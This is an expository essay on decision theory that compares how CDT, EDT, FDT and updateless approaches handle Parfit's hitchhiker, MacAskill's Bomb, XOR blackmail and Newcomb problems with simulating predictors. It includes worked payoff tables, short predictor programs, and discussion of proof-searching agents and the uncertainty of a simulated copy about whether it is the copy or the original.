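Leong also considers a driver who asks whether it is logically coherent for the traveller to be in town. But it is unclear what about a never-payer would make this incoherent. He can't have committed himself to refusing in an impossible situation if all impossible situations imply everything.

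Leong's own solution is to ask about inputs instead of situations. A decision algorithm receives a representation of its circumstances and returns an act. A lift's software might specify what to do when someone presses the button for the fourth floor, even if the building has only three floors. Similarly, we can give the never-payer's algorithm an input that represents arriving in town, and it will return "refuse", even though the never-payer will never arrive.

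In the formal version, one procedure converts each sequence of observations into a number that labels a kind of world, such as 2 for the world in which the traveller reaches town. A second procedure converts that number into an act, so it does not need to reason about the contradictory world that the number labels. A perfect driver takes the traveller if and only if the second procedure returns "pay" when given a 2. Leong later noticed that updateless decision theory already did something similar, because its mappings from observations to acts include observations that the agent could never make.

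If we can learn from the output for "town" what the never-payer would do there, we seem to have a way to reason about the impossible situation, and Leong may be wrong to call the original question meaningless. The driver can make her prediction either way. A bigger practical limit is that the input has to include everything that could affect the choice. If a traveller would pay only on a sunny day, the input "town" is not enough. A driver who reads faces can only describe the town and see how the traveller reacts.

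Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* discusses transparent Newcomb, but the same reasoning applies to Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller in town who knows that the driver predicts perfectly can infer that he is going to pay. Only that act is consistent with what he knows, so he has nothing to decide. To restore a decision, Leong would erase some of the traveller's knowledge, including where he is and what he will do. Two consistent histories then remain. In one he pays and loses $1,000, and in the other he is someone who would refuse to pay, and he dies.

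Paying is clearly better by this comparison. But Leong acknowledges that it considers the outcome for the agent at the end of the problem, whatever it has seen, instead of the outcome for the agent who has seen the favourable prediction. A follower of CDT will object that the traveller asking the question is in town. Erasing his knowledge gives him a decision to make, but it assumes the updateless view that a follower of CDT rejects.

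### How small errors affect EDT

EDT can't evaluate refusing to pay a perfect driver, just as it couldn't evaluate taking both boxes from a perfect predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT ignores acts with probability zero, so the traveller pays. Letting the driver make one mistake in 10,000 was supposed to make the question meaningful, but it reverses EDT's answer if the traveller isn't already certain of paying. Refusing then has a value of $0 and paying has a value of −$1,000, so the traveller refuses.

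The traveller who pays a perfect driver for this reason hasn't found any advantage in paying. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an EDT agent that can take either $1 or $100 and is certain it will take the $1. It takes the $1 because it can't evaluate taking the $100.

It also matters who makes the error. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it will then need a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit it. It therefore expects to lose $900 by taking the $100, so it takes the $1.

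The cosmic ray example can be adapted to Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the driver always knows what the traveller will do unless a ray strikes the traveller, who then needs a check-up costing $2,000. Anyone who refuses to pay in town must have been hit. Refusing saves $1,000 but is evidence of a $2,000 bill, so a follower of EDT pays. Uncertainty about their own behaviour can therefore lead the traveller to pay, whereas uncertainty about the driver leads them to refuse.

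### Proving too much

An agent that chooses by proving theorems about its own acts can go wrong in a different way. Suppose it looks for proofs of statements such as "if I refuse, I lose nothing", and chooses the act with the best proven result. From the premises that the driver is perfect and that the agent is in town, it can prove that it will pay. In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever the part after "if" is false, so the agent can also prove "if I refuse, I gain $10,000,000". If it finds this proof, it refuses. The driver can foresee that the agent would refuse when given the input "town", so she leaves it in the desert.

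Logicians who work on these agents call such statements spurious counterfactuals. Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies how they arise when a proof-searching agent knows too much about itself. In a common remedy, called playing chicken with the universe, the agent first looks for a proof that it won't take one of its options, and only then compares them. If it finds such a proof, it takes that option immediately. This would make the proof's conclusion false, so an agent that reasons correctly from true premises never finds one.

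This remedy alone would leave the traveller stranded. The premises "the driver is perfect" and "I am in town" imply that the traveller won't refuse to pay, so an agent playing chicken would refuse at once. The agent has to reason from the rules of the case without assuming that it has reached town, which again requires it to be updateless. Leong describes proof-based methods like this as tricks that let us act as though we had forgotten something without forgetting it.

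Schwarz objects that FDT makes the agent suppose something impossible. Separating inputs from situations doesn't answer this objection, which applies even when the driver makes mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such suppositions counterpossibles and try to formalise them, once with graphical models and once with proof search. Leong accepts that the distinction between inputs and situations gives little guidance about counterpossibles in general, such as what would follow if the thousandth digit of pi were even.

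### A mistake the traveller can't expose

The traveller in the desert can't falsify an unfavourable prediction. This rules out contrarians, but it creates a difficulty for infra-Bayesianism, a framework Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduces it as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for agents whose environment may be too complicated to represent, or may simulate what they will do. The agent considers a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy whose worst outcome under any of them is best.

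In one hypothesis the driver predicted "pay", and in another she predicted "refuse". If the agent's act contradicts a hypothesis, the framework assigns that outcome a very high utility, N. An agent that prepares for the worst never counts on getting N, so it usually ignores hypotheses that it is about to contradict.

Suppose surviving and keeping the $1,000 has a utility of 0.5, surviving and paying has a utility of 0.4, and dying has a utility of 0. With a 99% accurate driver, the values are:

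| | Driver predicted "pay" | Driver predicted "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in town | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × N |
| Refuse in town | 0.99 × N | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |

If N is 100, the worst case is 0.396 for paying and 0.005 for refusing, so the traveller pays. If N is 1, the worst cases are 0.01 and 0.005. Paying is still better, but by so little that a small change to the problem could reverse the result. With a perfect driver and any finite N, both worst cases are zero. If the driver expected the traveller to refuse, the traveller never reaches town, so what they would have done there makes no difference.

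Kosoy's framework has a condition called pseudocausality that excludes such cases. Roughly, if the predictor is wrong about an agent, the agent must have some chance of reaching a situation where it can prove the prediction wrong. Opaque Newcomb meets the condition because the agent always gets to choose. Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't meet it when the driver predicts perfectly, and neither does transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor that follows the full-box rule.

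Kosoy has suggested that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed in problems that fail this condition. An agent that learns from experience has to abandon a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out. A hitchhiker who never pays but found himself in town would have learned that the driver wasn't a perfect predictor, and would have no reason to keep following a policy designed for one. Kosoy later qualified this view, noting that an agent based on a newer version of the framework would take one box in a simple repeated version of transparent Newcomb under the full-box rule.

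## Bomb and XOR blackmail: predictions delivered in writing

Parfit's hitchhiker infers a favourable prediction from having reached town. In Bomb, a case by the philosopher William MacAskill, the agent reads an unfavourable prediction in a note, and an agent who follows FDT chooses to burn to death to save $100.

### A note beside a bomb

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict which box it would take, and she put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. She made one mistake in every trillion trillion (10^24) predictions. In a note, she explains that she predicted Right and therefore put a bomb in Left. The agent is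 the last person in the universe, has a happy life and will never face another prediction.

The predictor puts the bomb in Left for people she expects to take Right. This rule is easy to get backwards. If she instead put the bomb there for people she expected to take Left, being disposed to take Left would not protect them from it.

Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. A follower of FDT takes Left, reasoning that if its algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have done so too, and there would have been no bomb and nothing to pay. MacAskill considers this worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), which started a new round of argument.

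### What the simulation saw

An agent that takes Left whenever it reads the note makes the note's prediction false, so a predictor who handed it the note could not be almost always right about which box it takes. The stated failure rate makes sense for this agent only if she predicted how it would respond to the note, in which case she would give it the note only by mistake.

MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw, and one reader of the essay pointed out that FDT's advice depends on this. The simulated agent might have seen the bomb and the note, or it might have seen that Left was empty. Ignoring the predictor's rare mistakes, the four policies lead to these results:

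| On seeing a bomb, takes | On seeing Left empty, takes | If the simulation saw a bomb | If the simulation saw Left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | bomb, pays $100 | bomb, pays $100 |
| Right | Left | bomb, pays $100 | no bomb, pays nothing |
| Left | Left | no bomb, pays nothing | no bomb, pays nothing |
| Left | Right | no bomb, pays $100 | bomb, burns to death |

Most people would follow the conformist's policy, shown in the second row. If the simulated agent saw Left empty, this policy avoids both the bomb and the fee, and a mistake by the predictor costs the agent only $100. FDT then recommends it too, so all three theories recommend Right to an agent who sees a bomb.

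The theories disagree only if the simulated agent saw the bomb. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay asked why an FDT agent couldn't just take Left unless there was evidence of a bomb. This is the conformist policy again, and here it costs $100 because the simulated agent sees the bomb and takes Right, so the predictor puts a bomb in the real Left box.

### One chance in a trillion trillion

Suppose, then, that the simulation saw the bomb and the note. Let L be the financial loss that the agent would consider as bad as burning to death. Judged before the prediction, the average costs of the two possible responses to the note are:

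- take Left: 10^-24 × L
- take Right: (1 − 10^-24) × $100, or almost exactly $100

Left is cheaper unless L is above about 10^26 dollars, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If L is $10 million, the risk of burning costs the agent 10^-17 dollars.

FDT would still recommend Left if the predictor were much less reliable. If she errs with probability e, Left is cheaper on average when e × L is less than (1 − e) × $100. For an agent who sets L at $10 million, her error rate must be below about 1 in 100,000. If it were 1 in 1,000, taking Left would cost $10,000 on average, and FDT would recommend Right.

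Another of MacAskill's readers complained that people are bad at judging tiny chances of terrible outcomes, and proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is 99% accurate, taking Left costs $10 on average and taking Right costs $99. This makes FDT's advice less horrifying, but MacAskill's objection still applies, because someone who reads the note and takes Left pays $1,000 instead of $100.

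### Knowing what is in the box

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its circumstances and of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. It doesn't need to average over possibilities, because only one remains. FDT violates this principle when the agent knows the bomb is there.

Some people think no one should be completely certain of any fact about the world. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as its evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

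As one of MacAskill's readers pointed out, Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out paying Parfit's driver after reaching town. It rules out leaving the $1,000 in the glass box in transparent Newcomb too. Anyone who would pay the driver therefore needs a different argument against taking Left.

Abram Demski, a decision theorist who commented on MacAskill's draft, defends the updateless choice by comparing the agent who finds a bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at enormously favourable odds. The gambler may regret the result, but the bet was still a good one.

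The comparison overlooks that the gambler has already placed the bet and can't take it back, while the agent in front of the boxes can still pay $100 and live. To make the cases alike, the gambler would have to learn the result first and then be able to withdraw, and few gamblers would go through with a bet they knew they had lost.

MacAskill also argues that relying on earlier probabilities can't be right in general. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. Judged by your original beliefs, avocado is the better choice, yet you should obviously have hummus. Demski answers that an updateless agent compares policies, and "choose whichever I turn out to like" was the best policy even before the tasting. Such an agent does use what it learns, and it departs from ordinary reasoning only when its response to an observation affects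 what happens in cases where it observes something else, as in Bomb.

Demski adds that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. MacAskill's description includes such an account, and under it an agent that would take Left is extremely unlikely to find a bomb. But the agent in the description has found a bomb, and Demski's requirement gives that agent no new reason to ignore it.

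Bentham's Bulldog gives an example in which the bad outcome is common. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes you only if she expects you to cut off your own leg thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. She is right 99.9% of the time. If being awake is valuable enough, you should cut off the leg according to FDT. Defenders of FDT can't reply that this almost never happens, because 999 out of 1,000 people with this policy wake up and lose a leg. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000, so people who would pay the driver but keep the leg need a reason to treat the cases differently, such as the promise to the driver.

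MacAskill proposes using CDT to evaluate dispositions as well as acts. Being disposed to take Left may then be best, even though taking it is irrational. Separating the two evaluations is more natural here than in transparent Newcomb, because an agent disposed to take Left on seeing a bomb will almost certainly never see one.

### Predictors who act on a forecast

A defender of FDT, replying to Bentham's Bulldog, distinguishes "straight" predictors from "counterfactual" ones. A straight predictor forecasts what the agent will do and doesn't visibly change the situation in response. Newcomb's original predictor is straight because the box is opaque. A counterfactual predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise, as the driver does when she predicts whether the hitchhiker would pay in town.

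A straight predictor can't leave an informative note about her prediction. The note is part of what the agent sees, so she would have to write it before running the simulation. She decides what to do with the bomb only after running it, so the note would have to be the same whether or not there was a bomb.

The predictor could instead look for a note that would come true. A note saying "I predicted Right" comes true for anyone who takes Right on seeing a bomb, including a conformist. But to find this out, she has to work out how the agent would respond to a note she hasn't yet delivered, which makes her a counterfactual predictor.

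The same defender compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal can encrypt a company's files and demand $100 to unlock them. If the company refuses, it loses the files, but the criminal has also wasted work and attracted attention from the police. The criminal therefore attacks only companies that seem likely to pay.

| Bomb | Ransomware |
|---|---|
| predictor puts a bomb in Left | criminal encrypts the files |
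| agent takes Right for $100 | company pays $100 |
| agent takes Left and burns | company refuses and loses its files |
| predictor expects Left, so no bomb | criminal expects a refusal, so no attack |

A company that always refuses to pay will occasionally lose its files because a criminal has misjudged it. If the files are worth $5,000 and criminals misjudge 1% of such companies, refusing costs $50 on average. If criminals also misjudge 1% of the companies that would pay, those companies lose $99 on average, because 99% of them pay the $100 ransom. At these error rates, refusing is better only if the files are worth less than $9,900, so FDT doesn't recommend defying every extortionist.

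Nicolas Macé similarly treats a perfect predictor as a Stackelberg follower, which in game theory is a player who moves second, after observing the leader's move, and makes the best reply to it. The agent is the leader, even if the predictor acts earlier in time.

The comparison makes FDT's advice easier to understand, but it also brings in reasons that MacAskill removed from Bomb. A real company that refuses to pay may discourage later attacks and help put criminals out of business. Bomb has no later predictions and nobody else left to benefit.

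Treating the problem as a game doesn't settle what to do after a mistaken attack, either. Game theorists often require a strategy to be optimal from every point in the game onwards, including points the players don't expect to reach. Under that requirement, the company should pay once it has lost access to its files, and the agent in Bomb should take Right. Demski describes the updateless approach as dropping this requirement and choosing the strategy that is best for the game as a whole, so the disagreement over the requirement is the same as the disagreement over Bomb.

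### A promise made before the bomb

Some defenders of FDT present it as a theory of commitment. Nearly everyone agrees that committing to refuse a blackmailer who targets only people likely to pay would be useful. An agent could make one general commitment, to act in every situation in the way it would have been best to commit to. If it kept this commitment when faced with the bomb, it would take Left.

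This reading makes the choice seem less strange. It also answers the difficulty with the gambler, because an agent that has committed itself has already placed its bet. Like a resolute chooser, it is carrying out a plan. Whether a person could carry out such a plan while looking at a bomb is a psychological question.

But supporters of this reading can agree with MacAskill that taking Left is irrational when the time comes, and claim only that it was wise to become someone who would do it. A follower of CDT must also commit before the simulation, just as they had to commit before the predictor filled the glass boxes.

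### Doubts about the match

Bentham's Bulldog mainly complains that FDT gives no definite advice, because it still lacks a theory of logical dependence. One difficulty is telling whether two processes run the same algorithm. MacAskill had illustrated this with a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign on answers that should have none and leaves it off answers that should have one. The calculator is doing the same sums as an ordinary one if the minus sign means "positive" in the country where it was made, but it is computing something different if the sign has its usual meaning. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which description is correct.

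The defender who proposed the ransomware comparison answers with a "pragmatic" version of FDT, which doesn't need such a fact. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. It then looks for processes that match its own decision-making once their inputs and outputs are relabelled, as the two calculators do once we relabel the signs. It departs from CDT only if it can do better by using a match, after allowing for the chance that the match isn't real.

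Bomb is an easy case for this method because MacAskill stipulates that the predictor ran a simulation. If the predictor had instead put a bomb in Left for every English person, because the English usually take Right, an English follower of FDT would pay the $100. MacAskill finds it implausible that a small change in the predictor's method could change which box FDT recommends. But sharp switches are common when we compare options. As one reader replied, if a hotel's price rises gradually, a traveller will at some point choose a different hotel.

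A more serious problem is that an agent who finds the bomb has strong evidence against the story it has been told. Suppose there was initially a one in a billion chance that the predictor was a hoaxer who gives everybody a bomb and the same note. An agent that would take Left finds a bomb if the predictor is a hoaxer or if a genuine predictor makes a mistake, and a hoaxer is about 10^15 times more likely. So the agent is almost certainly facing a hoaxer, whom its policy couldn't have influenced.

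An updateless agent still takes Left, because with L at $10 million, the possibility of a hoax adds only one cent to the average cost of its policy, which remains far below $100. This strengthens MacAskill's objection, because the agent burns to death while almost certain that its willingness to do so had no effect on the person who planted the bomb.

Bomb passes Yudkowsky and Soares's informal test of fairness, because the outcome depends on how the agent would choose and not on which theory it uses, so FDT's defenders can't dismiss it as unfair. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, another reply to Bentham's Bulldog, argues that critics of "fair problems" would never scrutinise other ways of making decisions so closely. But the argument from winnings is no more decisive here than in transparent Newcomb. Agents that would take Left do better on average, but among agents that find a bomb, those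 that take Right do better.

### A letter that nobody can falsify

The prediction in the next case also arrives in writing, but the agent can't defy it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) calls the case XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The letter says that the predictor has sent it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

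- the house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter
- the house has termites, and the homeowner will not pay on receiving it

Before an inspection, her policy can only be to pay or to refuse when the letter arrives. If the predictor forecasts correctly, there are four possibilities:

| Policy | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
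| Refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

Both letters in the table are true. The predictor sends a letter to an infested house only if she expects the homeowner to refuse to pay, and to a sound house only if she expects the homeowner to pay. In either case, the opposite choice would make the letter false.

A follower of EDT pays. Once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that the house is sound and refusing is evidence that it has termites, so the agent expects to lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. A follower of CDT refuses because paying can't remove termites. A follower of FDT also refuses, because its policy affects whether it gets a letter but not whether the house has termites.

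Suppose 1,000 homeowners would pay and another 1,000 would refuse, and that a tenth of the houses in each group have termites.

| | Houses with termites | Letters sent | Average loss, all homeowners | Average loss, those who get a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 100 | 900 | $100,900 | $1,000 |
| Would refuse | 100 | 100 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

Payers and refusers have the same number of infestations, and payers are $900 poorer on average. Paying looks wise in the last column only because the predictor writes to payers whose houses are sound and refusers whose houses are infested. Levinstein and Soares subtract the $1,000 from payers even when no letter arrives, so the difference in their calculation is $1,000, but the conclusion is the same.

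EDT's advice also doesn't depend on the predictor being perfect. If she correctly forecasts the response of 99% of each group, she sends letters to 892 payers, one of whom has termites, and to 108 refusers, 99 of whom do. Paying is still much better news than refusing. Ten of these letters are now false, all because of mistaken forecasts.

Levinstein and Soares consider this case fatal to EDT. It is a serious problem for ordinary EDT, which conditions on having received the letter. An updateless version would refuse to pay, because before the letter arrives, a policy of paying provides no evidence about termites and costs $900 on average.

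| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reading the note in Bomb | takes Right, pays $100 | takes Right, pays $100 | takes Left, burns |
| On receiving the termite letter | refuses | pays $1,000 | refuses |

A follower of FDT refuses both the termite letter and a ransomware demand, but for different reasons. A company's policy of refusing can prevent an attack. The sender of the termite letter isn't threatening to cause any harm, and the homeowner's policy of refusing has no effect on whether there are termites.

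Even a homeowner who tries to defy the letter can't make it false. Suppose she has the house inspected, and decides to pay if it has termites and refuse if it doesn't. A letter would be false in either case, so an accurate predictor never sends her one. The predictor in Bomb can't withhold the prediction from an agent who would do the opposite, because the boxes are open and an empty Left box reveals the prediction as clearly as a bomb does.

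## A predictor that runs a copy of the agent

In MacAskill's Bomb, the predictor simulates the agent, and FDT's advice depends on what she lets the simulation see. Anyone who writes a predictor as a computer program must also choose what to show the simulated agent. Suppose the agent is a program too, and the predictor has its code and can run it. The agent's input is what it sees, "full" or "empty", and its output is "one" or "both".

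### Two programs

A predictor that follows the full-box rule needs only one line:

```
fill_box(agent):
    return agent("full") == "one"
```

This program runs a copy of the agent, tells the copy that the box is full, and puts the million in the box if the copy takes only that box. It halts whenever the agent does. When the agent is the contrarian, the copy takes both boxes, so the program leaves the box empty. The copy was told the box was full, but the real contrarian sees that it is empty and takes only that box.

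Another predictor might try to forecast the agent's final act. That act depends on what the agent will see, which is the predictor's own output, so the program has to work out its output first:

```
fill_box(agent):
    if fill_box(agent): sight = "full"
    else: sight = "empty"
    return agent(sight) == "one"
```

The final-act program begins by running itself, and that run begins the same way, so the program runs forever without reaching the agent. This happens even with an agent that always takes one box, so the contrarian isn't the cause. A consistent prediction exists for the one-boxing agent, and a program that tried each sight in turn would find it.

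*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) deals with a similar regress. Before two AI agents play a prisoner's dilemma, they watch a simulation of their own encounter, in which the simulated agents watch a further simulation, and so on. To end the regress, each simulation has a small chance, say 1%, of not being run.

We can add the same chance of refusal to the final-act program and have it return "empty" when it refuses. It then runs 99 copies on average before it stops, with these results:

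| Policy | Chance that the box is full | Chance that the agent does what was predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 99% | 99% |
| Always two-box | 0% | 100% |
| Conformist | 0% | 100% |
| Contrarian | 49.7% | 0% |

The conformist always finds an empty box because every copy passes on the "empty" that the refusal started. If a refusal meant "full", the conformist would always find the million. The contrarian's copies alternate. The deepest copy sees an empty box and takes one box, so the next sees a full box and takes both. Whether the real contrarian finds a full or empty box depends on whether the number of copies was odd or even, but the contrarian defies the prediction either way.

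### An agent that runs the predictor

An agent can also try to defy the prediction without looking at the box, by running the predictor's code:

```
defier(sight):
    if fill_box(defier): return "both"
    else: return "one"
```

Against the full-box program, the computation never ends, because the predictor runs the defier, which runs the predictor, and so on. It never ends against the final-act program either, but there the predictor gets stuck before it reaches the agent.

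Suppose the full-box program gives the copy an hour of computing time and leaves the box empty if the copy hasn't answered by then. The copy spends that hour running the predictor, which is still waiting for its own copy when time runs out, so the box stays empty. The real defier has more time. It runs the predictor for the full hour, gets the answer "empty" and takes one box.

The defier ignores what it sees, so it would also have taken one box on seeing a full one, and the predictor was wrong even by the full-box rule. Filling the box at the deadline doesn't help, because the defier would then take both. A defier with enough time can therefore falsify a conditional prediction, which a contrarian that reacts only to the box can't do.

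If the defier stops computing after an hour and takes some default act, a predictor that can run for longer can predict that act correctly. Lewis and Richardson saw that the result depends on which of the two can finish its computation.

A predictor can also look for a proof of what the agent will do instead of running the agent. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two such cases with an opaque box. The cases use two axiom systems, Peano arithmetic and the stronger set theory ZFC, which can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about such programs is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then each smaller payoff in turn, and performs the act in the first proof it finds.

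In one case the predictor searches through proofs in arithmetic without limit, while the agent searches only set-theory proofs up to a fixed length. Because the agent's search is finite, a proof in arithmetic can trace every step of it. The agent can therefore prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor proves that it does. The agent finds no proof that an action leads to $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box, which is full.

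The other case swaps the methods, so the predictor's search has to end and the agent can trace it to learn what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the best outcome the agent can prove is $1,000, from taking both. The agent takes both either way, and the predictor proves this in advance and leaves the box empty.

The agent with the unlimited search ends up $999,000 poorer because it works out the prediction, which in effect makes the opaque box transparent. It then takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT does when the box really is transparent.

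### Original or copy

In the full-box program, the copy sees a full box. If the copy takes one box, the original sees a full box too. An agent that sees a full box may therefore be unable to tell whether it is the copy or the original. Its choice has different effects in the two cases, because the copy's choice determines whether the original gets the million.

Neal uses this uncertainty to defend one-boxing on causal grounds. He thinks that predicting people with, say, 99.99% accuracy would require simulating their thoughts in detail, because a choice might depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks. He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On these assumptions, the simulated participant is conscious and cannot tell from its experience that it is simulated.

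Suppose each participant gives equal probability to being the original and being the copy, and both want the original to be rich. With an opaque box, taking one box costs $1,000 if you are the original and gains $1,000,000 if you are the copy. CDT values the difference at

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

so it recommends one box. For EDT the difference is $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy. This is about twice as large for a very accurate predictor, because EDT also counts what the other participant will probably do.

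Neal doesn't extend the argument to transparent boxes. In a note he calls such scenarios "not entirely coherent", because no predictor can be right about a contrarian. This is a good objection to the unconditional rule, but the full-box program works for contrarians that react only to the box, so we can apply his argument to that program.

Suppose a CDT agent would take both boxes if it saw an empty one. If this agent is the copy, taking one box gets the original $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If it is the original, taking one box costs it $1,000. One-boxing therefore has better causal effects on average if the chance of being the copy is above 0.1%.

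The agent's chance of being the copy depends on its own policy. If it expects to one-box when it sees a full box, the copy and the original both see a full box, so the chance is a half. CDT then favours one-boxing by $499,000.

If the agent expects to take both boxes, only its copy ever sees the million, because the predictor leaves the original's box empty. So if the agent sees the million, it should conclude that it is the copy, and that by taking one box it could get the predictor to put the million in the original's box. The agent therefore can't consistently plan to take both boxes and still think that this is the best choice when it sees the million.

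The program never shows a copy an empty box, so an agent that sees one knows it is the original and takes both boxes. The resulting policy is the same as FDT's, which is to take only the second box if it is full and both if it is empty.

Under the empty-box rule, the copy sees an empty box instead. An agent who sees a full box then knows that it is the original and takes both boxes. An agent who sees an empty box may be the copy, so it takes one box to make the predictor fill the original's box. This contrarian policy earns $1,001,000 under that rule, more than any other policy. A CDT agent follows the most profitable policy under each rule without updatelessness or logical dependence.

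### How far the argument extends

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether this works in general. "Ex ante optimal" means best as judged in advance, and "anthropics" here means the agent's beliefs about which of several possible positions it occupies. They judge policies in advance as EDT would, by supposing that the agent has each policy and working out what follows.

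One of their examples is a predictor that is right 75% of the time. With an opaque box, a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 on average and a policy of two-boxing $251,000. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it runs a copy of the agent and predicts correctly. The agent could then be the original after heads, the original after tails, or the copy after tails.

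Philosophers disagree about how to divide probability among such positions. "Thirders" give each a third, because each is occupied equally often in the long run. "Halfers" keep the probability of heads at a half and split the other half equally between the two tails positions, so the copy gets a quarter. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff either way, by $332,667 with the thirders' probabilities and by $249,250 with the halfers'.

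The thirder's figure agrees with the calculation made before the game. The game has 1.5 agents on average, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000, the difference between $750,000 and $251,000. Cooper and colleagues base their general results on this way of counting.

They show that a follower of CDT can always find beliefs that support the best policy to choose in advance, provided that the predictions, and anything else that depends on the agent's policy, change smoothly as the policy changes. When the agent can observe different things, such as a full or an empty box, the result holds for each observation separately.

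"Support" here means only that an agent who expects to follow the policy has no causal reason to depart from it. Other policies may meet the same condition. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a prisoner has a twin whose choices partly follow hers, and three policies meet the condition, including the worst one she could adopt.

Bomb shows how this can happen if the simulated agent also sees the bomb and the note. An agent that expects to take Right is equally likely to be the copy or the original. Taking Left would save $100 if it is the copy but burn it to death if it is the original, so it takes Right. An agent that expects to take Left is almost certainly the copy, because the original would find a bomb only once in a trillion trillion games. If the copy took Right, the predictor would plant a bomb, and the original would then take Left and burn. So this agent takes Left. CDT therefore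 supports whichever policy the agent already expects to follow, even though the policy of paying $100 is much worse when judged before the game.

The general results also require smoothness, so they don't cover rules with a jump, such as the one Nozick's predictor follows. It leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random, so it treats an agent that is certain to take one box quite differently from one that is 99.9% likely to. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable beliefs about one's position could lead CDT to the best policy. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a position that can't occur.

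### When the agent knows it is the original

Some predictors don't run a copy of the agent. One kind relies on proofs. Another, described by Neal, sorts people into categories by traits such as schooling and birthplace. If 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% do, such a predictor can be right about at most 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. It simulates nobody, and Neal thinks a participant should take both boxes.

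Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if the predictor didn't run a simulation. If we should identify with whatever is certain to act as we do, the predictor's method shouldn't matter. This saves the argument, but it requires the agent to hold the strange belief that it may be a step in someone else's calculation. The view still differs from FDT, in which an agent controls both its act and the prediction at once. Cooper and colleagues think it controls only one of them, depending on whether it is the real agent or the prediction.

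A person who rejects functionalism might also feel sure of being the original, because if simulations have no experiences, anyone who has experiences isn't a simulation. Neal accepts that someone who believes this should treat the predictor like one that uses categories, and so take both boxes. But an accurate simulation of that person would follow the same argument, conclude that it was conscious and take both boxes too. The predictor acts on what the simulation does, so the original would find an empty box even if the argument is sound when the original makes it.

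The copy also has to care about the original. Neal considers a copy that expects to be switched off after choosing and doesn't care what the original wins. Such an agent should choose as though it were the original, because if it is the copy, its choice doesn't affect anything it wants. If it sees the million, it should then take both boxes under both CDT and EDT.

Neal finds this indifference bizarre in a human. He argues that we change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in such a narrow sense would have no reason to care about their own future. But an engineer could write a program that values only money paid to the machine it is running on, and Neal's argument gives that program no reason to change.

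An agent that can tell whether it is the copy does best, because it can take one box as the copy and both as the original, and leave with $1,001,000. The full-box program is then right about the copy but wrong about the original. Even a trivial difference is enough for the agent to tell which it is. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins whose shoes are different colours. If each twin knows the colour of her own shoes, she knows which twin she is, and CDT no longer gives her a reason to cooperate.

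Kovarik and colleagues found the same problem when their device ran only one simulation. The simulated agents had nothing to watch, so agents who have watched a simulation know that they are real, and they defect. With nested simulations, nearly every agent has watched a simulation, and each has to consider that someone may be watching it. Cooperation can then be stable, for example if each agent cooperates unless a simulation has shown the other defecting. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end.

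The predictor has to reproduce the agent's surroundings as well as its thoughts, so that the agent doesn't notice a difference. Neal therefore requires the room to be isolated from the outside world. The simulation must also finish before the real agent starts to think, so the predictor has to either run it faster than real time or slow the agent down, perhaps with a strong gravitational field.

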